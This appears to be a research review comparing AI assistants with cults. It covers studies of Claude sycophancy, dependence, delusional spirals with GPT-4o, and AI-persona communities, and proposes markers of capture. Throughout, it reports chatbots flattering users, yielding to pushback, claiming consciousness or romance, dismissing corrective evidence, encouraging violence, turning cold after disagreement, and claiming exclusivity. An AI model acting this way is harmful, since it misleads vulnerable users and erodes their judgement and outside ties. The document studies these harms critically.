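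The rate per conversation may also differ from the rate per person. Someone who talks to Claude about her feelings every evening has far more conversations than someone who asks for a recipe once a month, so fewer than 1 in 1,200 users might be severely attached. The share could also be higher, because a severely attached user may have many conversations about spreadsheets that show no sign of the attachment.

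The greater difficulty is that Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation. Imagine a man who opens a new chat every night to ask whether he should text his ex-girlfriend. Someone who read one of these chats would see a request for advice on a small decision, and would have to read three months of them to notice that he no longer decides for himself.

The ratings are fairly rough. When the researchers compared them with one person's ratings of 50 conversations, Claude gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. But on a four-step scale, a one-step error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. Severe cases are so rare that even occasional errors of this kind could change the rates considerably, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

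The summaries show more clearly what dependence looks like. In the severe cases, users worried about running out of messages and dismissed therapy or family as useless. They also kept coming back after saying they would manage on their own, a sign of dependence that none of the trials measured. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have no working support from other people. Most had some support, and Claude filled the gaps in it.

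The guests who joined Moon's church also had weaker outside ties. Galanter measured those ties before the guests decided whether to join, but a single transcript can't show whether a user's isolation came before the reliance.

Disempowerment potential was also more common in conversations with stronger amplifying factors. The method may explain part of this link, because the same model rated both from the same text, and signs of one may have raised its rating of the other.

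### When users act on what Claude wrote

About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and often that they had acted on it. In about 1 in 5,600, a user had done something that seemed to go against their own values.

The second group included people who sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. Some returned to say they regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate theories that someone was watching them, mostly held on to those beliefs.

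These figures probably miss many cases. A user who regrets sending a message has little reason to tell Claude, and if they do so in a new conversation, this method would not link the two conversations.

In most of these exchanges, people asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and Claude told them, without having pushed them into anything. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude obliges. That is accurate but incomplete, because a company still decides how its assistant responds when someone asks it to take over. Guests also chose to attend Moon's workshops, and their choice did not make the methods used there harmless.

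### Users liked the riskier conversations

People can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same disempowerment ratings to more than 500,000 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. About 80% had received a thumbs up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three forms of disempowerment.

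This suggests that the preference for agreeable AI seen in experiments also exists among people with real problems. It is weaker evidence than the experiments in one respect, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who choose to rate a conversation may also be unusual.

Users who had acted against their values gave Claude lower ratings than average, but this is almost true by definition, since the researchers often identified such cases by the users' expressions of regret. More worryingly, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. Complaints are therefore a poor way for a company to find out when its assistant misleads people, because the most thoroughly misled users are the least likely to complain.

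To test whether training on human preferences would make the problem worse, Sharma and colleagues examined one of the reward models that score Claude's replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and looked at which ones the reward model scored highest. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

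One of the invented conversations also shows how hard it is to say what counts as disempowering. A tired user with a report due has not eaten by one in the afternoon and asks the AI to "just decide for me". The researchers compare two replies, both of which tell the user to stop and eat. They class the first as disempowering because it gives firm orders, while the second adds that the user knows their own situation best. The reward model scored the first reply higher, and many hungry people would also prefer it.

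If disempowerment potential includes being direct with someone who is tired, it is less alarming that people like it. The real conversations were rated on a different scale, which measured significant or repeated delegation, so this problem is probably smaller there.

### An unexplained rise

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

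The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it continued gradually for months, and a change caused only by the new models should have been more sudden. Conversations also shifted towards personal topics, but that can't be the whole explanation either, because potential rose within those topics too.

Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Anthropic says its newer models have generally been less sycophantic than older ones, which is a reason to suspect changes in users as well as in Claude. The available data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

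### Where Claude gives in

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked specifically at sycophancy. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users. Of the conversations that remained, they kept about 38,000 (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. It checked, for example, whether Claude was willing to disagree and whether its praise fitted the merits of an idea. This method is closer to this report's definition of sycophancy than counting affirmations would be.

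Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships came up so often that they accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped people see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

Mistakes may be hardest to notice on these topics. Someone who gets bad advice about a tax form will probably find out, but nobody can check whether a sign from God was real. When a user describes a relationship, the person best placed to correct the account is usually the other person in it, who isn't part of the conversation.

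Sycophancy was also twice as common when users had pushed back against Claude, and people pushed back most often about relationships. Claude may start with a balanced answer and then give way. A user who keeps arguing until Claude agrees could think an impartial adviser has confirmed their view, when Claude agreed because they persisted.

Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models. In a test on conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so it is unclear how much the new training contributed. The study also can't show what people did with the advice. About 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, but others may have done so without mentioning it.

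### Nineteen people who came to harm

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat histories through a survey and the Human Line Project's support group. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot keep building on each other's statements until the user holds a delusion, which is a belief that evidence does not shift.

The 19 histories contain 391,562 messages. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. Many histories began with something ordinary. One person was writing a screenplay and grew attached to a character, then fell in love with the chatbot after it played the character and wrote love letters. Another asked for career advice and eventually planned a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A third discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to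 notify space agencies.

In one case, a user shared articles and the opinions of people they knew, all of which cast doubt on the chatbot being conscious. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the user that their discovery had put them in danger. This comes close to capture, because the chatbot weakened the influence of people who might have corrected the belief.

The researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might contain, had a language model apply them, and then checked a sample by hand.

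| Content of the message | Average share of that party's messages | Histories with at least five | Flags that human raters agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 19 of 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 38% | 19 of 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims or implies feelings or consciousness | 21% | 18 of 19 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9% | 14 of 19 | 11 of 12 |
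| User expresses romantic interest | 6% | 15 of 19 | 9 of 12 |

The last column shows that some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The model was good at recognising declarations of love and claims of consciousness but poor at recognising grand significance, so 38% is probably too high.

Moore and colleagues found at least one sign of what they call sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (more than 80%, according to one passage of the paper). But they counted affirmation whether or not it was warranted, and included messages that simply restate what the user has said, as a good counsellor might. Much of this could be ordinary validation. Without logs from people who came to no harm, it is impossible to say whether 70% is unusual for GPT-4o.

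The claims of consciousness are stronger evidence, because they seem unlikely to be a routine part of help with emails or homework. But the researchers left out histories with no signs of delusion, so the ones they kept were bound to contain such signs.

Some participants also wrote about harming themselves or other people, and one died by suicide. The chatbots often acknowledged the person's distress, but they discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only slightly more than half of cases. They discouraged violence even less often, and sometimes encouraged it. Most of these messages came from two or three people, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often chatbots fail in a crisis, but these chatbots did fail people who were in serious danger.

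### What went with longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at the same relative point. They continued more than 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be conscious.

When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within the next three messages were about seven times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply consciousness were about four times as high.

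The chatbots' declarations may not have kept people talking, although the researchers write at one point that such themes "promoted" very long conversations. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably both write romantic messages and talk for hours, even if its replies make no difference. The analysis allowed for how far a conversation had got, but not for differences between people. If those who wanted a romance were also the heaviest users, that alone could produce the result.

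An experiment that assigned replies at random, like the one on goodbyes, could test whether claims of consciousness keep people talking, but it would be hard to justify with vulnerable people.

Some participants showed signs of dependence, though long conversations alone don't necessarily indicate it. Several invented rituals or coded messages to carry their chatbot's personality from one session to the next, and feared that the company would erase it. One person realised that the chatbot might have lied but decided to stay out of loyalty, saying that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

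### From conversations to people

The two collections show a similar pattern. In Sharma and colleagues' data, reality distortion most often developed when a user suggested something doubtful, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the answer. The distortion grew in most of these conversations. The similarity between the collections makes it less likely that delusional spirals occur only with GPT-4o or only among people who contact a support group.

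But combining the two does not show how many people end up like Moore's participants. A severe conversation in the Claude sample might be the only one its user ever had, or one of hundreds. And nobody can calculate a rate from 19 people without knowing how many others used chatbots in the same way and were fine.

Random samples of conversations could also easily miss people like these. Half of the conversations in Moore and colleagues' collection had no more than about 14 messages, while the longest had 5,067. One participant had 984 conversations over 19 months, and a researcher who drew one at random might well have found a short, unremarkable chat.

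To find out how many people become dependent or lose their judgement, researchers would need to sample users instead of conversations and follow each one for months, with their consent. They would also need to ask about the users' friends, work and decisions, which logs record only if someone mentions them. Only AI companies have enough data to draw such a sample. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and says that studying each user's conversations together could help it recognise patterns that develop over time.

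## How far assistants resemble high-commitment groups

An assistant can praise and comfort someone as steadily as the hosts at Moon's workshops did, but it asks for very little in return.

| Mechanism | In the groups | Shown for AI? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early affirmation | Members praised guests and rarely left them alone | Yes, for general-purpose assistants | Models side with users far more often than human advisers do |
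| Relief from distress | People felt better while they stayed close to the group | Yes, for general-purpose assistants, but only briefly | People feel better after talking to an agreeing assistant |
| Weakening of outside ties | Rules limited contact with outsiders | Not shown | Users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives but saw people as often |
| Rising demands and investment | Members gave up more and more time, work and property | Not shown | Assistants ask for little beyond a subscription |
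| Conditional affection | Members had to behave as the group expected | Only for some companion apps | Interviews and chat excerpts |
| Control of information | Some workshops hid the church's name and listened in on calls home | Not shown, apart from individual cases | A chatbot dismissed articles and the views of people the user knew |
| Authority | Members revered a leader | Yes, for general-purpose assistants, but rarely | Severe submission in about 1 in 3,900 Claude conversations |
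| Cost of leaving | Leavers could lose their home, job and friends at once | Grief: yes, for general-purpose assistants. Pressure to stay: only for some companion apps | Reactions to the loss of GPT-4o; replies to goodbyes |

### Praise, comfort and authority

Assistants resemble high-commitment groups most closely in the affirmation they offer, but in the groups, affirmation led to deeper involvement. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) describes joining an abusive group as a series of small steps, such as an introductory meeting and then a residential stay. Each step brings the newcomer closer to the group's authority, and warmth makes the early steps attractive. An assistant is also warm, but it usually doesn't lead the user through a similar series of steps.

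Some users develop a convert's sense of mission. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named Brooks, who discussed mathematics with ChatGPT. It told him that it was great the ideas had come to "someone like you", because he had a unique perspective. He came to believe that their work could break encryption and had made ChatGPT sentient. Moon's early converts also thought they had a part in saving the world, but they had joined people who already believed it, whereas Brooks's mission developed during his conversations with ChatGPT.

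Relief from distress matches only half of Galanter's relief effect. The other half is that distress returns and draws people back when they pull away, and nobody has shown that this happens when people use an assistant less. After a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most people who said goodbye to the AI felt better after doing so, but this is weak evidence of how they felt a week later.

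Users less often treat an assistant as an authority over them. In the most extreme conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, users gave Claude titles like "Master" or "guru", asked its permission for basic decisions and wrote "you know better than me". Other titles, such as "mistress" and "daddy", suggest some of this was sexual role-play. A human guru can use such obedience to get money or free labour. In these conversations the users set up the hierarchy themselves, and Claude had no cause for them to serve. They could still be harmed by following bad advice.

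### Isolation, demands and leaving

High-commitment groups often separate members from other people on purpose. According to *Understanding Cult Membership*, cults insist that members give up people and things they used to value. General-purpose assistants have no such rule, but they might weaken outside ties indirectly. In one of the short experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had discussed a problem with the agreeing AI were more likely to feel they had talked it through enough (d = 0.26). A woman who feels that way may not ring her sister about it. Over three weeks, however, people who used the agreeing AI spent as much time with others as people who used the neutral one.

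Individual conversations can be much worse. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which Claude labelled people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users what to do about the relationship. Adam Raine's family told the US Senate that ChatGPT had said Adam's brother knew only the side Adam chose to show him, but that it had "seen it all". A recruiter who wanted to separate a teenager from his family might say something similar. These cases show that a general-purpose assistant can behave this way, but they don't show that it usually does.

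Assistants differ most from high-commitment groups in what people give up to take part. Members of such groups may sign over their property, while assistant users can keep their savings and their jobs. Users do invest something, since a companion with a year of shared history is hard to replace. One explanation of why demanding communes lasted is that the demands put off half-hearted people. Assistants have no such filter, so we should expect them to have many lightly attached users and only a few devoted ones, which is roughly what the surveys and conversation logs suggest.

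Groups can also make affection depend on obedience. In *Grieving the Living*, a study of former Jehovah's Witnesses, participants described shunning, isolation and lost relationships after leaving. A general-purpose assistant doesn't normally become less friendly when a user disobeys it or returns after a month away. The companion that blocked a woman after every argument came closer to shunning her, though she still had her family and friends.

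Control of information also works differently. At Boonville, members listened in on a guest's phone calls, whereas a chatbot can't stop anyone from reading a newspaper and can only argue against what they read. In the case Moore and colleagues describe, arguing was enough, but only because the user trusted the chatbot more than the people they knew.

### Getting in without a recruiter

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that many people drift into an emotional relationship with an assistant while using it for something else, without anyone inviting them to. They compare this to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate on a task until one mentions something personal and the other responds warmly. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a tense email may start complaining about the colleague they're writing to. If the reply is comforting,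 they are more likely to bring ChatGPT their next problem.

Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later choices easier than others. Their main evidence comes from the ChatGPT trial in which Fang and colleagues asked participants, before and after, whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
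|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The trial assigned the topics at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the larger shift. This fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found with the agreeing AI. But participants only said what they would prefer, and they may not act on it.

The trial also can't show that people start seeking emotional support by accident. The researchers asked the personal group to discuss personal matters. The non-personal group most resembled people who use ChatGPT for work, and its preferences barely changed, but its instructions discouraged the drift that Shi and colleagues describe.

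The evidence for the drift comes mostly from a study of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. The study shows how some relationships began, but it doesn't measure how many people use an assistant for work for years without confiding in it. Shi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of conversations on general-purpose platforms involve emotional support.

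If they are right, entry is less deceptive than it was at Boonville, but harder to notice. A guest there had to accept a dinner invitation, and could have asked who was paying for the meal. Someone may come to rely on an assistant without ever deciding to. Shi and colleagues want assistants to notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support. That might help people notice, but the banner warning about sycophancy did little to reduce the influence of sycophantic responses.

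### A host who never gets tired

Assistants also have advantages that human recruiters lack. Shi and colleagues point out that AI is available at any hour and is never tired, stressed or distracted. The psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026) argues that controlling people has always taken a lot of labour, since a leader needs charisma and energy and can manipulate only so many followers. He imagines gurus selling AI copies of themselves that know everything about each follower and talk to them all night. He acknowledges that much of this is speculation.

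Moon's workshops certainly involved real labour, yet most guests still didn't join. Even if an assistant influences each person much less than the church did, it could affect far more people because it can talk to millions at once.

Constant availability doesn't guarantee that an assistant will keep its appeal, though. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people could talk to the warm AI every weekday, but it had lost most of its extra appeal by the end of the month.

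An assistant also adapts to one person, which may make strange beliefs grow faster. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) compares this with charismatic Christian communities, where people learn to hear God's voice over months of practice. At first, believers have to imagine both sides of the conversation. A chatbot supplies the other side immediately, and its user is free of a community's pressure but also lacks its protection, such as a pastor who might notice if something goes wrong.

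### Why outside ties mattered in one case and not the other

The evidence conflicts most sharply over who is most at risk. Guests who joined the Unification Church had weaker outside ties than those who dropped out late, although both felt equally close to the group. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, the strength of people's social networks did not change the effect of the agreeing AI. That result covers the trial's four main outcomes, including where people would go for advice, but not satisfaction with social life.

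Chance could explain the conflict, since both studies were too small to be reliable on this point. Larger samples would settle this.

Outside ties might also affect how much people use an assistant without changing what each conversation does to them. A man who lives alone and a man with a wife and a busy social life may be equally charmed by a chatbot that agrees with them, but the first will probably have more free evenings to spend talking to it. Galanter's guests could leave whenever they liked, so this difference would show up in who stayed. Ibrahim and colleagues paid everyone to have the same 12 conversations, which would hide it.

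Or ties may matter only when people have to choose between them. Joining Moon's church full time meant leaving other people behind, but having twelve conversations with a chatbot doesn't. If so, ties should matter among people who use an assistant so much that they spend less time with others.

Friends also can't object to something they don't know about. A convert's parents usually noticed that their child had moved into a commune. But *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), the study of the Reddit community, found members hiding their AI relationships from the people around them. When a relationship is hidden, the number of friends someone has would matter less than whether any of them know about it.

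Differences in how much people use AI seem the most likely explanation, because surveys have separately found that isolated people turn to chatbots more. That would also make the result of the three-week trial less reassuring, because isolated people who respond to each conversation like everyone else could still be affected more if they have many more conversations.

One study could test most of these ideas. Researchers would first measure participants' social ties and ask whether anyone close to them knew about their AI use, then randomly assign them an agreeing or a neutral assistant. Later, they would stop paying participants but leave the assistant available, and see who kept using it. If isolated people returned more often, but each conversation affected them no more than it affected others, social ties would mainly influence how much people use the assistant. If ties made a difference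 only among the heaviest users, the need to choose would be the better explanation.

### Communities formed around AI personas

Most users have no fellow believers, but a few have formed groups. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the software engineer Adele Lopez describes hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly more, whose owners believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many of the personas wrote about spirals, recursion and consciousness, and people now call this loose set of beliefs "spiralism".

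The users often posted jointly with their persona and called the pair a "dyad". They shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to awaken similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which are files for restoring a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half seemed to work, even on GPT-5. Some users set up forums and websites to spread the beliefs.

These communities have several features that assistants normally lack, including a creed of sorts, fellow members and efforts to convert others. But they seem to form in the opposite order from Moon's church, where friendship with members came before belief. In Lopez's account, people usually bonded with a chatbot and adopted its ideas before they looked for others who had done the same.

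The communities also have little structure. Pollak and colleagues found some coordination within the groups but little overall order, and say it is unclear how much exists offline. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* calls one of the communities "cult-like". According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, Lopez rejected the word "cult" because the AI systems do not act in a coordinated way. The cult researcher Matthew Remski, quoted by CultNEWS101 (2025), calls spiralism "a shared spiritual hobby" with a powerful and ambivalent agitator.

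Lopez prefers to compare the personas to parasites because they spread through people and, in her view, mostly harm them by encouraging false beliefs. She concedes that many cases are fairly benign. One commenter objected that she had studied the texts and largely ignored what the people believed. Someone who sincerely thinks a conscious being needs help might post its manifesto out of kindness, much as Christians share the Bible because they think it is true. Lopez replied that kindness was part of it, but that the AI had also inflated people's sense of their own importance.

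We can't tell from Reddit posts how firmly spiralists hold their beliefs, because people may write things they only half believe. Balch learned of the UFO followers' private doubts only by living with them and interviewing people who had left, and nobody seems to have studied spiralists that closely. Lopez reports that interest declined in August 2025, when OpenAI temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, and that people often recovered after catching their AI in a blatant lie. If that is accurate, many spiralists could still change their minds.

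Some communities of this kind do not promote a creed. In the Reddit group that *My Boyfriend is AI* studied, about 12% of discussions were about community and mutual support. Members who hide their relationship from everyone else may have no other humans to talk to about it. The group could ease their isolation or make it easier for them to keep avoiding their families.

### Is the comparison useful?

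Some former members of high-commitment groups see similarities between those groups and AI assistants. Missildine's *The Black River* reports a former cult member's list of parallels between AI and her own indoctrination, including unlimited positive regard, frictionless companionship, isolation and a single controlled source of truth. The first two fit the evidence on assistants well. Isolation and a single controlled source of truth fit some severe cases but not ordinary use. A list of parallels also leaves out the differences between assistants and such groups, which are large.

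Pollak and colleagues make a narrower comparison, arguing that susceptible people can develop false beliefs when a close relationship between two parties combines unequal power with few outside checks on reality. They see this in cults, between gurus and students, and in controlling romantic relationships. An assistant is more like a partner in a close couple than like a commune, so research on controlling partners may be more relevant than research on cults.

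Others think the comparison borrows from a theory of brainwashing that never had good support. Richardson argues in *A Critique of “Brainwashing” Claims About New Religious Movements* that the theory served the interests of groups such as members' parents, therapists and the leaders of competing religions. Robbins argues in *Constructing Cultist “Mind Control”* that the debate about mind control hid other conflicts, which arose because the new movements threatened existing institutions and norms. People who find loving a chatbot distasteful may likewise find it easier to say that a machine has captured its users than to explain why they disapprove.

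The other side of that dispute also offers little support for the comparison. In *The Process of Brainwashing, Psychological Coercion, and Thought Reform*, Singer holds that social and psychological pressure can radically change how people think and behave. She cites as one example the Soviet purge trials of the 1930s, in which the accused falsely confessed to crimes. But those defendants were prisoners of a state that could execute them, and a chatbot has no comparable power over anyone.

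The anthropologist Beth Singler told TechRadar, in *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God*, that users can steer chatbots into spiritual conversations, which then confirm spiritual stories from the training data. Earlier technologies offer a less sinister precedent than cults do. The telegraph, for example, helped set off a boom in Spiritualism. This account explains the mystical content better than the cult comparison does, but it doesn't explain why someone would keep asking an assistant whether to shower or eat first.

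Richardson and Robbins make a strong case against the word "cult" but a weaker one against the measurements. Galanter's figures on outside ties have problems, but researchers can use them without believing in brainwashing. Galanti (1984), in *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, reached a similar position after her weekend at Camp K. She didn't find the brainwashing she had expected, but she was struck by how strongly ordinary friendliness had influenced her, and she wanted education about such groups to cover that. An assistant could influence people in the same way, and anyone looking only for a leader or physical confinement would miss it.

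## Telling support from capture

To find out whether an assistant supports or captures its user, researchers have to watch how the relationship changes over time, because there is no leader, creed or physical confinement to look for. The cases suggest six markers of this change.

Outside ties and claims of exclusivity concern the user's relationships with other people, while the ability to overrule the assistant concerns the user's judgement. What happens when the user tries to leave, and whether the assistant stays warm when they disagree, show how free the user is to leave. Rising use with falling benefit is a sign of dependence more than of capture, since capture can continue while the user still benefits from the relationship.

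| Marker | Sign in the assistant | Sign in the user | How to measure it | Most likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside ties over time | Runs down the user's friends or family | Sees and confides in people less each month | Ask the user every month, and a friend if the user agrees | A house move, an illness or a new baby |
| Leaving or cutting down | Pleads, blames the user or ignores the goodbye | Keeps going back after resolving to stop, and copes badly without it | Scripted goodbyes, and a planned week off | Ordinary grief at a loss |
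| Warmth after disagreement | Turns cold until the user gives in | Hides doubts to keep the peace | Disagree in a script and compare the tone before and after | A quarrel that the user asked it to act out |
| Use against benefit | Encourages more use whatever the effect | Talks to it more and gets less from it | Log the time spent and the user's mood the next day | A bad month, when people want more comfort and feel worse anyway |
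| Overruling the assistant | Gives firm verdicts on things it can't know | Stops going against its advice | Record the user's own view before and after the advice | Following good advice |
| Exclusivity | Presents itself as the only one who understands | Says they need nobody else | Search conversations for such claims | Affectionate exaggeration |

### How to read the markers

A decline in a person's outside ties is a better sign of capture than having few ties at the start. Guests with weak ties were more likely to join Moon's church, so having few friends may be a sign of risk, but a lonely person who has just started using a chatbot hasn't lost any relationships to it. Feeling better doesn't rule out capture, since research that Petrova describes suggests that AI companions can improve people's mental health while weakening their offline relationships.

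A friend can often judge a person's social life better than the person can. But many people hide an AI relationship, so a study that required a friend's report would exclude them.

An assistant can also strengthen outside ties. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. One woman's chatbot, Lexa, encouraged her to talk to other people, and she told it that doing so had helped. Lexa also sensibly suggested a therapist, but the woman replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

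An assistant may respond politely to a goodbye from a user who still can't stay away over the next few weeks. Another woman in the study told her companion that she felt guilty for not making more time for it, although it had just expressed support and admiration. She also said it had helped keep her alive, so abruptly taking it away to test her dependence could have been dangerous.

A planned week off from the assistant is a gentler test of dependence than an update or deletion, because the user knows the assistant will still be there afterwards and has less reason to grieve. Studies in the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* describe people grieving after updates or deletions, but grief alone shows only that they were attached. During a week off, it matters more whether the user sleeps, works and sees people as usual, and whether they go the whole week without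 the assistant.

When a user disagrees, an assistant can go wrong by turning cold, which punishes the user for having an opinion, or by dropping a sound objection. Dropping the objection keeps the conversation pleasant, so staying warm is a good sign only if the assistant doesn't also give way. Anthropic found that Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users had pushed back.

Benefit is best measured on a different day from use. Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a few minutes, so a rating at the end of a conversation can be high even if the person feels no better the next morning. A person who is recovering may also get less from each conversation because they need less help, but they would normally use the assistant less too.

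The ability to overrule an assistant is the hardest marker to measure. Someone who always follows its advice may have stopped thinking, or may be getting good advice. Researchers could ask people for their own view, then show them a mix of good and poor advice and see which they accept. A person who changes their mind only for the good advice is still using their judgement.

Claims of exclusivity are more worrying from the assistant than from the user, because a supportive assistant has little reason to make them. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, users made such claims in only 16 of 12,726 messages, so even a perfectly accurate search for them would miss most people in trouble.

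The evidence behind the six markers is uneven. Evidence for the effect of manipulative goodbyes comes from randomised experiments, while evidence for conditional warmth comes mainly from interviews with 16 people. Nobody has shown that general-purpose assistants weaken the average user's outside ties, and there is no tested cutoff score for capture. Outside ties and the ability to leave probably deserve the most weight, because they are part of what capture means and other people can check them.

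### Why hours, warmth and attachment aren't enough

Hours of use are easy for a company to count, but they don't by themselves distinguish support from capture. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can mean casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance or a central role in managing a person's emotions. A novelist who spends three hours a night acting out scenes with a chatbot may be doing it for work.

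Low hours of use are more informative than high hours. A person who talks to an assistant for five minutes a day is unlikely to be neglecting friends because of it, but they could still use those five minutes to ask it to make every decision for them.

Warmth is a poor way to tell support from capture because more warmth doesn't always have a stronger effect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to a moderately warm AI rather than the warmest one. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies that took the user's side swayed people about as much when they were cold as when they were friendly.

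The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes looking at how well a person adapts when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, rather than at how attached they are. Attachment is part of most good relationships, and someone might be strongly attached and adjust within a month, while someone with a weaker bond stays distressed for much longer. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome.

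### Two users over twelve weeks

Nadia and Owen are hypothetical users. Both have recently been through a divorce, and each starts talking to an assistant about it in the evenings. Their use rises at the same rate, and each spends a total of 54 hours with the assistant.

| | Nadia, week 1 | Nadia, week 12 | Owen, week 1 | Owen, week 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with the assistant | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
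| Sadness at the thought of losing it (0–100) | 20 | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| Evenings with friends or family | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Change in mood the morning after a chat (points out of 10) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Times they went against its advice, out of five | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A company that tracked only hours and attachment would see no difference between them.

In week 8, Nadia and Owen both try to go a week without the assistant. Nadia misses it, rings a friend instead and goes back the next Monday because she enjoys it. Owen starts using it again on the second day. He tries to stop twice more and fails both times.

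When Nadia tells her assistant that it is wrong about her ex-husband, it explains why it still disagrees, then helps her write the message she wants to send. Owen's assistant becomes curt when he contradicts it and only becomes friendly again once he apologises. Later it tells him that his sister will never understand him the way it does.

Some of this could still have an innocent explanation. If Owen's sister moved abroad in week 5, for example, he would have fewer evenings in company and a lower mood whatever the assistant did. Her move wouldn't explain his three failed attempts to stop or the assistant's behaviour. If his social life recovered when he finally cut down, the case for capture would be stronger.

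Most real users will be harder to classify. If Owen's case had matched Nadia's twelve weeks except that he had stopped going out, it would be reasonable to ask him about that but not to conclude that the assistant had captured him.

### Questionnaires about dependence

Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires, many adapted from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, other questionnaires are new but may mix up emotional and practical dependence, or measure emotional bonds instead of dependence.

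A programmer with a deadline might agree with a statement such as "I feel anxious when I can't use the chatbot" as strongly as a widower who can't sleep without saying goodnight to his AI companion. They would get the same score, but the programmer might need no help, or a very different kind from the widower.

One study in the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty in stopping. By that definition, someone who can't stop using a chatbot but feels no attachment to it doesn't count as addicted.

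Some instruments measure these things separately. The 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people, distinguishes emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Its questions about replacing human contact come closest to the marker of outside ties. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence and problematic use as separate outcomes in their ChatGPT trial.

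Better scales would not fix weak study designs. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies of reliance on conversational AI and related topics. Sixteen provided weaker evidence, six provided moderate evidence and none provided stronger evidence. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so another reviewer might have chosen or graded them differently.

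### The dispute over addiction

The main argument for caution comes from a review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which found that 12 studies did not establish true attachment or addiction. Dolan reports that the review separated physical robots from software and examined what each study had measured, regardless of the terms it used. One of the 12 surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% felt at least moderately supported by it. That figure doesn't show whether any of them had lost control of their use.

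The review's first search records did not survive, so the list of studies had to be checked and partly rebuilt, and it is not presented as complete. The review also covers work only up to 2025, so it doesn't include the Claude conversations in which Sharma and colleagues saw people return after saying they would manage on their own.

In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, other researchers (Treuer and Incze, 2026) argue that chatbot use can be a behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity rather than a drug. They suggest that intensive use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations and does not test these claims.

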